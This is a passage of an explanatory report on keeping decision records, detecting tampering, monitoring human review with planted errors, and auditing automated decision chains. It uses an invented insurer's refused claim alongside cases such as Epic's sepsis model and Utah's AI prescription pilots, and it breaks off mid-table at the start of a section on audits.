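Someone investigating why a claim was refused may need records from long before the claim arrived. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that organisations make their decision processes "reviewable" by keeping the records that people need to assess both a single decision and the whole process. The paper takes the idea from English administrative law. Courts that review a public body's decision mostly examine whether the body reached it properly, rather than whether it was the right decision. They check, for example, whether the official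 considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and did not hand the whole decision to someone else.

A court can check much of this without understanding how a model works, by looking at which factors its designers chose and what data went into it. Cobbe and colleagues think the same way of reviewing decisions would work for both public bodies and private companies, though they do not want to hold companies to the standards of public bodies.

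They divide the process into four stages that cover the whole life of a system. Most of the insurer's decision chain, from intake to execution, falls within the decision-making stage.

| Stage | Steps | What the insurer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Why it wanted a scoring program and what the program replaced; the risk assessment and any changes that followed; the contract, including any right to information from the provider |
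| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Where the old claims came from and who labelled them fraudulent; which versions the developers tried and dropped; test results, and who chose the measure of success |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training and instructions; inputs and outputs for each claim; what the reviewer saw and did; the letter or payment that followed |
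| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system, why, and what they found; what the insurer changed; what it disclosed, to whom and on what basis |

The early records matter because they contain choices that nobody can see in an individual case. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of software that predicted reoffending in the United States. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black people medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that it was fair because black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate. In practice, software cannot meet both definitions of fairness at once. If the developers record which one they chose and why, other people can at least dispute the choice.

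The insurer's cut-off is one such choice. If the data team and the head of claims had each written down what they assumed about the other's work, anyone who read both notes would have seen the problem.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens at the decision-making stage, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedures. The insurer's manual may require reviewers to open every invoice, but only a record of their work would show whether they do.

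Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything. An investigator who receives ten million log entries may learn as little as one who receives none, and a company can overwhelm someone with data on purpose. Records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the forum that will use them. These criteria are sensible but general. Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to later work, so an organisation that follows their framework still has to decide what to write down about each case.

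### The record of one refused claim

Suppose a pipe bursts in a claimant's kitchen on 11 July 2026. The plumber dates the invoice 11.07.2026, but a smudge makes the 7 look like a 1, and the insurer's intake software reads the date as 11 January. The policy began on 1 February. The insurer refuses the claim on 21 July. A complete decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What nobody could answer without it |
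|---|---|---|
| Input | Date of damage: 11 January 2026 | Which fact did the refusal depend on? |
| Source | Intake software read the date from the plumber's invoice with 60% confidence; image attached | Could the fact be wrong, and where could someone check it? |
| Model version | Scoring program 4.2, in use since 2 June | Did an update change the result? |
| Configuration | Intake passes dates on without confidence figures | Why did the scoring program treat a guess as certain? |
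| Threshold | Refuse at 80 or above; data team, 9 March | Would another cut-off have changed the result, and who chose this one? |
| Recommendation | Score 87: refuse | Did the reviewer follow the software or overrule it? |
| Review | Reviewer saw the score and recommendation, not the invoice; 14 seconds | Was the human check a real one? |
| Rule | Policy terms, section 3: no cover for damage before the start date | Did the contract allow the refusal? |
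| Authority | Reviewer 17, who may refuse claims up to €5,000 | Who decided, and did they have the power to? |
| Reasons | Damage on 11 January; cover began on 1 February | What would the claimant have to disprove? |
| Limits | Not a finding of fraud | Can anyone treat the claimant as dishonest because of this refusal? |
| Action | Refusal letter sent 21 July, 16:05; no payment | What did the insurer do as a result? |
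| Challenge | Appeals team, by 21 September; a clearer copy of the invoice will reopen the claim | Where can the claimant go, and with what? |

The insurer made the wrong decision, but the record makes the mistake easy to find. The claimant sees that the record dates the damage to January, and sends a better photograph of the invoice. The appeals employee sees that the software's confidence was only 60% and that the reviewer never looked.

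Without its source, the January date looks like an established fact. If the entry about the review is missing, the reviewer appears to have confirmed the date. The model version and configuration matter less to this claimant, who can win the appeal without them. But without the configuration, the insurer would struggle to work out why the software accepted a bad reading and which other claims to reopen.

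A reviewer who had a file open for only 14 seconds cannot have studied it, so a short viewing time can show that a check was not real. A longer time, such as ten minutes, does not prove that the reviewer studied the file, because they may have left it open while doing something else.

The insurer should also record its reasons when it makes the decision. American courts judge a government agency's action by the grounds the agency gave at the time. In 2020, Brandes notes, the US Supreme Court confirmed that courts should be suspicious of reasons an agency supplies later. That rule does not apply to private insurers, but the same concern does, because an insurer facing a complaint has an incentive to find the best available reason, which may not be the one it acted on.

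### Records scattered across systems

No single system at the insurer is likely to hold all 13 entries. The intake software has the date and the confidence figure. The provider may be the only party that knows the exact model version. The cut-off is in a settings file, the reviewer's authority is in a staff policy, and the payment system has the letter. An investigator would have to match these records by claim number and time, assuming every system had kept them.

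Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem". He found more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions, but none combined what the model did, which rules applied, how the systems were connected and how people oversaw the result. He proposes a schema that puts all four in one record per decision.

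The most useful fields for a divided decision chain describe the boundaries between systems. Each record lists the earlier decisions that fed into a decision, which system made them, and how the later system used them. The record of the refusal would therefore point to the record of the intake software's reading, where an investigator would find the 60%. Solozobov found no earlier proposal to record these boundaries in their own right.

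The schema is weaker on human review. When a person changes the software's output, the schema requires the original and new outputs, the person's identity, their reasons and the time. When a person accepts the output, it requires only a note that there was no override, and that note would be the same whether the reviewer had read the invoice or ignored it. The insurer could fix this by recording each approval as a separate human decision, for which the schema always requires a name and a reason. It would also have to add a field for what was on the reviewer's screen.

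For a learned model, the schema records the inputs, version, output and confidence but not why the model produced that output. Solozobov evaluated the schema by comparing it with other formats and making estimates from published speed tests, so the evaluation doesn't show how the schema would work in a real company.

Many companies may lack the information to fill in such a record. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Piernot that the privacy professionals' association IAPP published in November 2026, describes companies that connect their own software to an outside AI service. These companies often log what they send and what comes back, but often don't log which version of the model answered, what instructions and retrieved documents it received, which settings and thresholds were in force, and how other software processed the answer afterwards.

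The article gives no figures for how often this happens. If a company tests a model in spring and the provider replaces it in summer, the company may be unable to tell which version refused a customer in autumn. Such a company could record the input and the recommendation for the burst-pipe claim, but not the model version, configuration or threshold. It can't reliably recover these later, so it has to ask the provider to send the version number with each answer.

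### How a log can reveal tampering

Suppose the claimant complains to an ombudsman, and a manager at the insurer wants to change the reviewer's recorded time from 14 seconds to 140. In an ordinary database, the manager might be able to do this without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such a change much harder to hide.

A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints below are invented and only four characters long, to make them easier to read. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters.

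| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, score 87, refuse | none | a1f3 |
| 2 | 14:03, approved after 14 seconds | a1f3 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 16:05, refusal letter sent | 7c20 | e94b |

If the manager changes 14 to 140, the fingerprint of entry 2 changes from 7c20 to, say, 58d6. Entry 3 still contains 7c20, so anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will notice the mismatch.

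A determined manager could also put 58d6 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's fingerprint, which might then become b07e. The chain would look consistent again, and the change would be discovered only if someone outside the manager's control had kept a copy of e94b. Some of the systems Solozobov reviews therefore rely on an outside notary or regularly publish a fingerprint on a public blockchain. Such chains are usually called "tamper-evident" because they can reveal a change but not prevent one.

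Even honest corrections must leave earlier entries unchanged. When an appeals employee reverses a refusal, the system adds a new entry that refers to the original, and both remain readable.

An intact chain can still be incomplete, because it protects only the entries that were written. If reviewers can refuse 50 claims at once on a screen that isn't connected to the log, those refusals will be missing and every fingerprint will still match. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the party under examination cannot establish that nothing was left out. To check for omissions, outside auditors need to compare it with records that the party doesn't control.

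The hash chain also doesn't ensure that an entry is true. It would preserve the misread January date just as it would a correct one. A hash chain on the Post Office's Horizon system would have preserved the false shortfalls it recorded.

### Valid records that answer nothing

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if an outsider can use it, together with its cited evidence but no other help, to explain the decision, work out what people may and may not rely on it for, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. From these four uses he derives ten questions that every decision record should answer.

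Software can check some of this, and Brandes tested how much. He wrote three fictional records, about a disputed label in a dataset, permission to publish an image and a change to a clinical trial's registration. He then made 164 copies, each with one fault, and ran them through the basic check of a record format he had designed earlier. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, in which an answer was blank, a field specific to that type of decision was missing, or two parts of the record did not fit together. It also accepted a record with no claim, no rule, no reasons and no way to challenge the decision.

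Three additional checks caught the remaining faults. That was bound to happen, since Brandes designed both the faults and the checks, and he says that the numbers do not predict performance on real records. Two other test records are more informative because they passed every check:

- The first was false. It reported a unanimous decision about the label, although one person and a model had disagreed. Nothing in the record gave this away, and only a comparison with the labelling platform's own log would have exposed it.
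- The second was a truthful record of a wrong decision. A system had applied a rule about changes made after a trial began to a change made before it. The record contained the rule and both dates, so a careful reader could find the mistake.

The refused burst-pipe claim is an example of the second kind, because the error is easy to find from its record. The first kind is much more dangerous, because a better form would not have helped.

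Brandes also applied his questions to a format that others had designed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove or restrict content must give users a statement of reasons and send a version of it to a public database. He examined what the database format can hold and then graded 25 real statements, each from a different platform.

| Question | Can the format hold an answer? | Statements with a full answer (of 25) |
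|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who claimed it? | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | Yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | No | 1 |
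| Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can they not repeat? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

The statements did well on who had decided and what they had done, but poorly on why. The format has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, yet 18 of the 25 statements contained no such explanation, or 24 on a stricter reading. Making a field compulsory did not ensure that platforms filled it in properly. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know the date of the content and had copied in a different date so that it could upload the statement.

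The sample is only 25 of the more than 4.7 billion statements in the database, and 23 of the 25 came from one day. A language model graded them, and Brandes alone checked the grading. The missing route of challenge does not necessarily mean users were never told how to challenge a decision, because the law requires platforms to give that information in the notice they send to the user, and Brandes did not examine those notices. But a researcher or journalist who relies on the public database cannot tell what users were told.

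The burst-pipe record covers most of the ten questions, but it should also show which parts of the decision someone could repeat. The insurer could run version 4.2 on the same claim again but could not repeat the reviewer's judgement.

### How people respond to record-keeping

Recording people's work also changes how they do it. In the 1990s, the scholar Philip Agre observed that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and that workers then adapt to the tracking. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea and argues that the same happens when organisations keep records to be accountable.

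In a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Seventy-four said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, while only 31 mentioned legal compliance. Records that companies design for their engineers will often lack what a claimant or court needs.

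Fifty-eight respondents said that record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some said that colleagues had become more careful and thorough. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues warn that staff may also delay entries, classify events favourably or invent them.

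A hash chain with an outside copy of the fingerprints would have revealed the changes before and after the audit, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer from entering a false reason.

The survey can't show how common falsification is. Respondents came from an online recruitment platform, and most had five years' experience or less. Each described only what they had noticed, and people who falsify records try to hide it, so the survey could easily have missed some.

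Organisations can also use records to watch staff. Nearly half of the respondents, 47, said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one complained of an "Orwellian feeling". This is a problem for the burst-pipe record, because the time a reviewer spent on a file is valuable evidence for a court but also a tempting performance measure for a manager. If the insurer rewards speed, as Cigna's scorecards appeared to, reviewers will click faster. If it punishes short times, they will leave files open while doing something else, and the recorded time will no longer show how long the review took. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for worker surveillance. The insurer could, for example, let investigators see individual times but give managers only team averages.

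### Privacy and cost

A file that explains a household claim can reveal private details, such as when nobody was at home and what valuables were kept there. Cobbe and colleagues point out that detailed records can do harm if they leak, and that police and intelligence agencies may take an interest in them. They recommend strictly limiting access and recording who has viewed which records.

Solozobov suggests storing fingerprints of personal information instead of the information itself. Someone with the invoice can then prove it is the one the insurer used, but nobody can read the invoice from its fingerprint. This works for a photograph but does not work well for a date, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of every date in a year and look for a match.

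Keeping personal information outside the chain also makes it easier to delete. Data protection law can require a company to erase information, but a hash chain works only if nothing in it changes. If the chain contains only the fingerprint of the invoice, the insurer can delete the invoice and leave the chain intact. Nobody can check the date again after that, so the insurer should keep the invoice at least until the time for an appeal or lawsuit has passed.

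Storage would cost the insurer very little. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes. Excluding photographs, 1,000 claims a day would need about 7 gigabytes a year at the upper figure, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Speed would not be a problem either. His lowest estimate for a hash chain is about three full records a second, so a day's claims would take less than six minutes.

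The calculation is different for a payment network that makes thousands of decisions a second, or for an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps on one case. For fast systems, Solozobov proposes three levels: a minimal record for every decision, more detail for those above a risk threshold, and a full record for the most serious. Any such scheme depends on recognising a serious case in advance. If the insurer kept full records only for claims over €5,000, it would have almost no record of the burst pipe claim.

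Reviewers' time is the larger constraint. Writing reasons for all 1,000 claims, at one minute each, would take almost 17 of the 28 hours they have between them. Writing reasons only for the 100 or so claims that the software recommends refusing would take less than two hours. That seems a reasonable compromise, since claimants rarely ask for an explanation when their claim is paid.

### The AI Act's rules and dates

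The EU's AI Act contains separate rules for logs and explanations. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs should help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer. Solozobov reads these articles as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but the wording he quotes covers only recording events and keeping the logs.

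Six months is short compared with how long disputes take. OQ's case against SCHUFA lasted more than seven years. A lender could therefore delete its logs long before a court asked for them, unless a longer period was "appropriate" for credit scoring or another law required it.

Article 86 comes closer to requiring a decision record. It gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A log of events would not be enough for that explanation. Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these rules would probably not apply to the household insurer.

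The duties on logging and human oversight were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, sets these dates:

| What the rules cover | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
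| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the logging duties until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years by making no significant changes to the system's design.

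The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define those systems, so people will probably find it hard to use the right before December 2027.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

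The draft standard on logging is ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for consultation. The catalogue entry for an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives June 2027 as the planned date of publication in Europe, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. The entry describes a standard for logging events in AI systems, so a lender could follow it fully and still have no record of why it turned someone down.

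## Monitoring people and software together

A good decision record can show why the insurer refused one claim, but not how often its decision chain goes wrong across the 1,000 claims it decides each day. For that, the insurer needs monitoring. Someone has to measure the chain continuously while it is in use, and a named person has to act on the results.

Organisations can easily measure the software alone and miss the effect of human review. The insurer's scoring program wrongly recommends refusing 40 of the day's 1,000 claims. (All the insurer's numbers are invented.) If it makes no other mistakes, the program is right 96% of the time. That figure is the same whether reviewers correct all 40 errors or none, so it doesn't show how many of those 40 claims the insurer ends up wrongly refusing.

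A better program can even leave claimants slightly worse off. If reviewers catch 35% of the 40 errors, 26 wrong refusals get through each day. Suppose the provider then cuts the program's errors to 30, and reviewers, noticing that it is nearly always right, check less carefully and catch only 10%. Now 27 wrong refusals get through, but the data team would report the drop in program errors as a success. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, treats technology, staff qualifications and the organisation of work as parts of one work system, which organisations should improve together. For the insurer, that means counting the wrong refusals that reach claimants as well as the wrong scores.

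### What each measure can hide

| Measure | How the insurer calculates it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of recommendations that reviewers change | Whether reviewers agree with good advice or fail to read it |
| Review time | Time between opening a file and deciding | Files that reviewers leave open unread, and very quick approvals behind a respectable average |
| Disagreement between reviewers | Share of claims on which two reviewers, working separately, reach different results | Mistakes that both make, perhaps because both trust the score |
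| Appeal and reversal rates | Share of refused claimants who appeal, and share of appeals that succeed | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |
| Changes in inputs | Shifts in what arrives, such as the share of blurred photographs | Whether the decisions have become worse |
| Outcomes in a random sample | Share of wrong results when an experienced employee re-examines claims picked by chance | Rare errors, and errors the employee also misses |

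The override rate is easy to calculate, but a low rate can mean either that the software makes few errors or that reviewers miss many. Suppose the software recommends 100 refusals each day and reviewers change 14 of them, correctly each time. The override rate is 14% whether the software makes 14 errors and the reviewers find them all, or it makes 40 and they miss 26.

Appeals come from people with a reason to look for mistakes, so a successful appeal is good evidence that something went wrong. But the number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. If one in ten of the 26 wrongly refused claimants appeals, about three errors a day come to light. If the insurer hid the appeals form at the bottom of its website, even fewer errors would come to light and its appeal rate would look better.

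Changes in inputs give the earliest warning. Suppose a new version of the insurer's app compresses photographs too much, and the share of dates that the intake software reads with low confidence rises from 5% to 12%. That is 120 claims in a day instead of 50, which is too large a rise to be chance. The data team could notice the problem by that evening, while appeals might take weeks to reveal it. But the rise doesn't show how many of the extra uncertain dates led to a wrong refusal.

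A random sample comes closest to measuring what the insurer wants to know, but its usefulness depends on which claims the insurer samples from. A sample of 50 from all 1,000 claims would contain only about one wrong refusal. After the reviewers' 14 changes, the insurer refuses 86 claims a day, 26 of them wrongly, so a sample of 50 refusals would contain about 15 wrong ones. Re-examining those 50 claims would take 25 hours, at half an hour each. The insurer should also sample some of the claims it paid, to learn how much fraud it misses. Banks have a harder problem, because an insurer can check a refused claim by ringing the plumber, but a bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

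### Planting known errors

The insurer could work out its catch rate from the random sample and the overrides together, but planting errors in cases where it already knows the correct answer would be quicker.

To test its reviewers, the organisation takes 60 old claims that experienced staff have confirmed as valid. It attaches a recommendation to refuse each one, based on mistakes the software really makes, and adds three a day to the reviewers' queue for 20 working days. The system intercepts each test claim after the reviewer's decision, so no letter goes out. At 100 seconds per claim, the test takes 100 minutes of reviewers' time.

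Suppose the reviewers catch 21 of the 60. The catch rate is 35%, but with only 60 tests, chance could have made it higher or lower than the true rate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 24% to 48%. At a 35% catch rate, about 26 of the software's 40 wrong refusals a day get through. The number could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 30, which is more than half even at the low end.

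The result becomes more useful if the insurer breaks it down by type of error. Suppose reviewers caught only three of the 30 planted errors that were misread dates, but 18 of the other 30. The obvious explanation is that their screen doesn't show the date. Adding the invoice to the screen might help much more than telling reviewers to concentrate, which would achieve very little.

The insurer also needs to plant some correct refusals. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult because the insurer can only plant kinds of error it already knows about.

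These 60 tests are too few to rank the four reviewers. Each reviewer would see about 15, and one who caught five could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to Donald Broadbent's 1964 remarks on radar monitors and industrial inspection. In the airport version, called threat image projection, an X-ray machine inserts a prerecorded picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If the screener misses a fake, a message appears saying so, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe.

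The method also works for testing people and software together. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the CTX 5000, a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically and works with human screeners.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted-image scores at least partly reflected how well screeners detected real items. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than of the planted images. An airport that treated its planted-image score as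 its real detection rate would therefore overestimate its security, and the insurer could overestimate its reviewers in the same way.

Screeners have reason to object to the method. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic to screeners. Screeners can learn to recognise such fakes instead of bombs, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images may make the method less effective.

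Using the scores to judge individuals may also be unfair. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the EU requires extra training for anyone below a threshold, although some screeners happen to get harder images than others. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people instead of luck. They recommend at least 80% when a score can affect someone's job, which took 214 images on average. At three planted errors a day shared among its four reviewers, the insurer would need more than six months to show each of them even 100.

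The tests became less informative as scores rose. By the last half-year, so many screeners were finding nearly all the planted images that it took 189 images to reach the 70% level. The screeners may have improved or got used to the pictures, and the data could not show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, and people tend to miss things they hardly ever see, so planted images give screeners practice as well as testing them. The images can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of busy checkpoints in which the share of planted items that screeners found fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly quickly.

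### Epic's sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model warned hospital staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many American hospitals that keep their medical records in Epic's software used the model with little independent evidence of how well it worked on their own patients.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

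The researchers also calculated how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random scoring would achieve 50%. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but the figure in Michigan was 63%. Epic replied that the researchers had not made the adjustments that hospitals need to make before using the model. If so, each hospital had even more reason to measure the model's performance locally, to check whether its adjustments had worked.

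A sepsis alert helps only if it gives doctors information they don't already have. In Michigan the model flagged just 183 patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. In a later study from the same university, Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only scores produced before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture. It had apparently been picking up the doctors' own suspicions from the medical records. A hospital that tested the model without considering what its doctors were doing would have credited the software with detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected.

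Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. This addresses much of the original problem, but hospitals still have to measure what happens after they switch the alerts on. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines the model as one of four documented cases in its study of an "accountability vacuum", in which organisations have not clearly assigned tasks such as validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Epic had built the model, but checking whether it worked required outcome data from the hospitals' patients.

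### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has made monitoring a condition of using a medical AI system. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The pilot covers only skin treatments for mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe acne see a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

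ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | 8 weeks |
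| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet targets that include 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events. The state must also approve the move in writing.

These thresholds should catch a system that fails often. If doctors would agree with 90% of a system's prescriptions in the long run, it has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on its first 100 patients. The thresholds are much worse at detecting smaller shortfalls. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 92% would pass almost one time in five.

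Rare harms are harder still to detect. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, about 60% of groups of 500 would include no such case. The first two stages might last only 12 weeks in total, so harm that takes six months to develop would not appear in them.

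In the third stage, the number of cases that doctors review matters more than the percentage. Suppose the system makes a certain mistake in 1% of prescriptions. If it issues 1,000 a month, doctors review 100 and will see no example of the mistake in about one month out of three. If it issues only 200, they review 20 and will see no example in about four months out of five. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with mistakes that patients notice, but a patient with a useless cream may stop using it without reporting a problem.

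Agreement with doctors also needs a careful definition, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In January 2026 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors agreed with its renewal decisions in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second doctor's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. Human Progress explains that the 97% covers cases where at least one of two doctors agreed. A split between the doctors therefore counts as agreement with the AI. If two doctors each agreed with 80% of decisions, independently of each other, at least one of them would agree with 96%. Nolla's first stage also uses two doctors, so how strict its 95% target is depends on how the company counts a split.

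Doctors and software can also agree because both lack the same information. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), pharmacy records don't reliably contain information such as recent laboratory results and blood pressure trends. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) points out that renewing a prescription often requires someone to judge whether laboratory work is overdue or the patient's condition has changed. A doctor who sees only the pharmacy record might approve a renewal for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the monitoring would count the renewal as a success.

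### Who gets the alert and who can stop the system

Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, describe "silent failure", in which a medical AI system seems to operate normally while it gradually becomes less useful. Hospitals often rely on staff to report incidents, but a slow decline may not produce an incident for a long time. The framework proposes minimum standards for how often hospitals report performance, separate results for different groups of patients, and a response that begins automatically when performance falls far enough. Nobody has yet tested the framework. The automatic response is the easiest part for organisations to forget, but performance reports are of little use if nobody has to act on them.

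At the insurer, each alert should go to someone who can deal with its cause. Alerts about a jump in uncertain dates should go to the data team, and alerts about a low catch rate should go to the head of claims, who decides how long reviewers spend on each file. But the head of claims, like any owner of a decision chain, has a reason to avoid bad news, so a copy should also go to someone outside the department, such as the company's risk officer, with a deadline for a response.

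Reviewers who see 15 planted errors a week and have a true catch rate of 35% might catch three one week and eight the next without any change in how they work. An alert based on a single bad week would therefore often be false, and people would learn to ignore it. The insurer could instead calculate the catch rate over the last 60 tests and keep same-day alerts for large jumps in the inputs.

Somebody must also be given the authority to stop the system, preferably before a crisis. The University of Michigan's hospital set up a committee to govern its clinical AI before the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the hospital's sepsis model began producing spurious alerts, because the pandemic had changed who was in hospital and what a fever was likely to mean. Clinicians told the committee, which switched the model off. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal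 of Medicine* in 2021.

Expertise without this authority may achieve much less. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board complained that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the state had signed the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board could only ask the state to suspend the pilot, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation in the first phase (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*), and the pilot went on. The state may well have been right, since nobody had reported a serious safety incident to it.

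In the acne pilot, the company, Nolla, measures its own performance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. The state controls the move from one stage to the next. One advantage is that doctors keep checking every case if the state does nothing. Once the third stage begins, however, the AI keeps prescribing until someone intervenes or the twelve-month agreement runs out.

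The insurer could let any senior reviewer pause automated recommendations to refuse, but require the risk officer's agreement to restart them. If reviewers had to ask permission to pause the software, 26 families a day may be wrongly refused until the next meeting, whereas an unnecessary pause loses the company some time. Before agreeing to a restart, the risk officer could ask for a new set of planted errors to check that the repair had worked.

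This is realistic only if the insurer can manage without the part it has stopped. If reviewers assessed the 100 likely refusals themselves, at five minutes each, they would need a little over eight of their combined 28 hours a day. They would then have about 80 seconds for each of the other 900 claims, which is tight but possible for a few weeks. If stopping the software meant that no claims were paid, the reviewers would probably leave it running.

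## What audits can and cannot establish

The insurer does its own monitoring, so a regulator or a claimant has to take its word for the results. An audit is one way to check them. An auditor examines a system, a process or a decision against stated criteria and reports to a forum. Audits vary widely in what they cover, and people often treat a good result for one thing as a good result for another.

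### Three things an auditor can examine

| Object of the audit | Question at the insurer | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Does the scoring program rate claims correctly? | The program, and test claims with known answers | Bad inputs, a bad cut-off, careless review |
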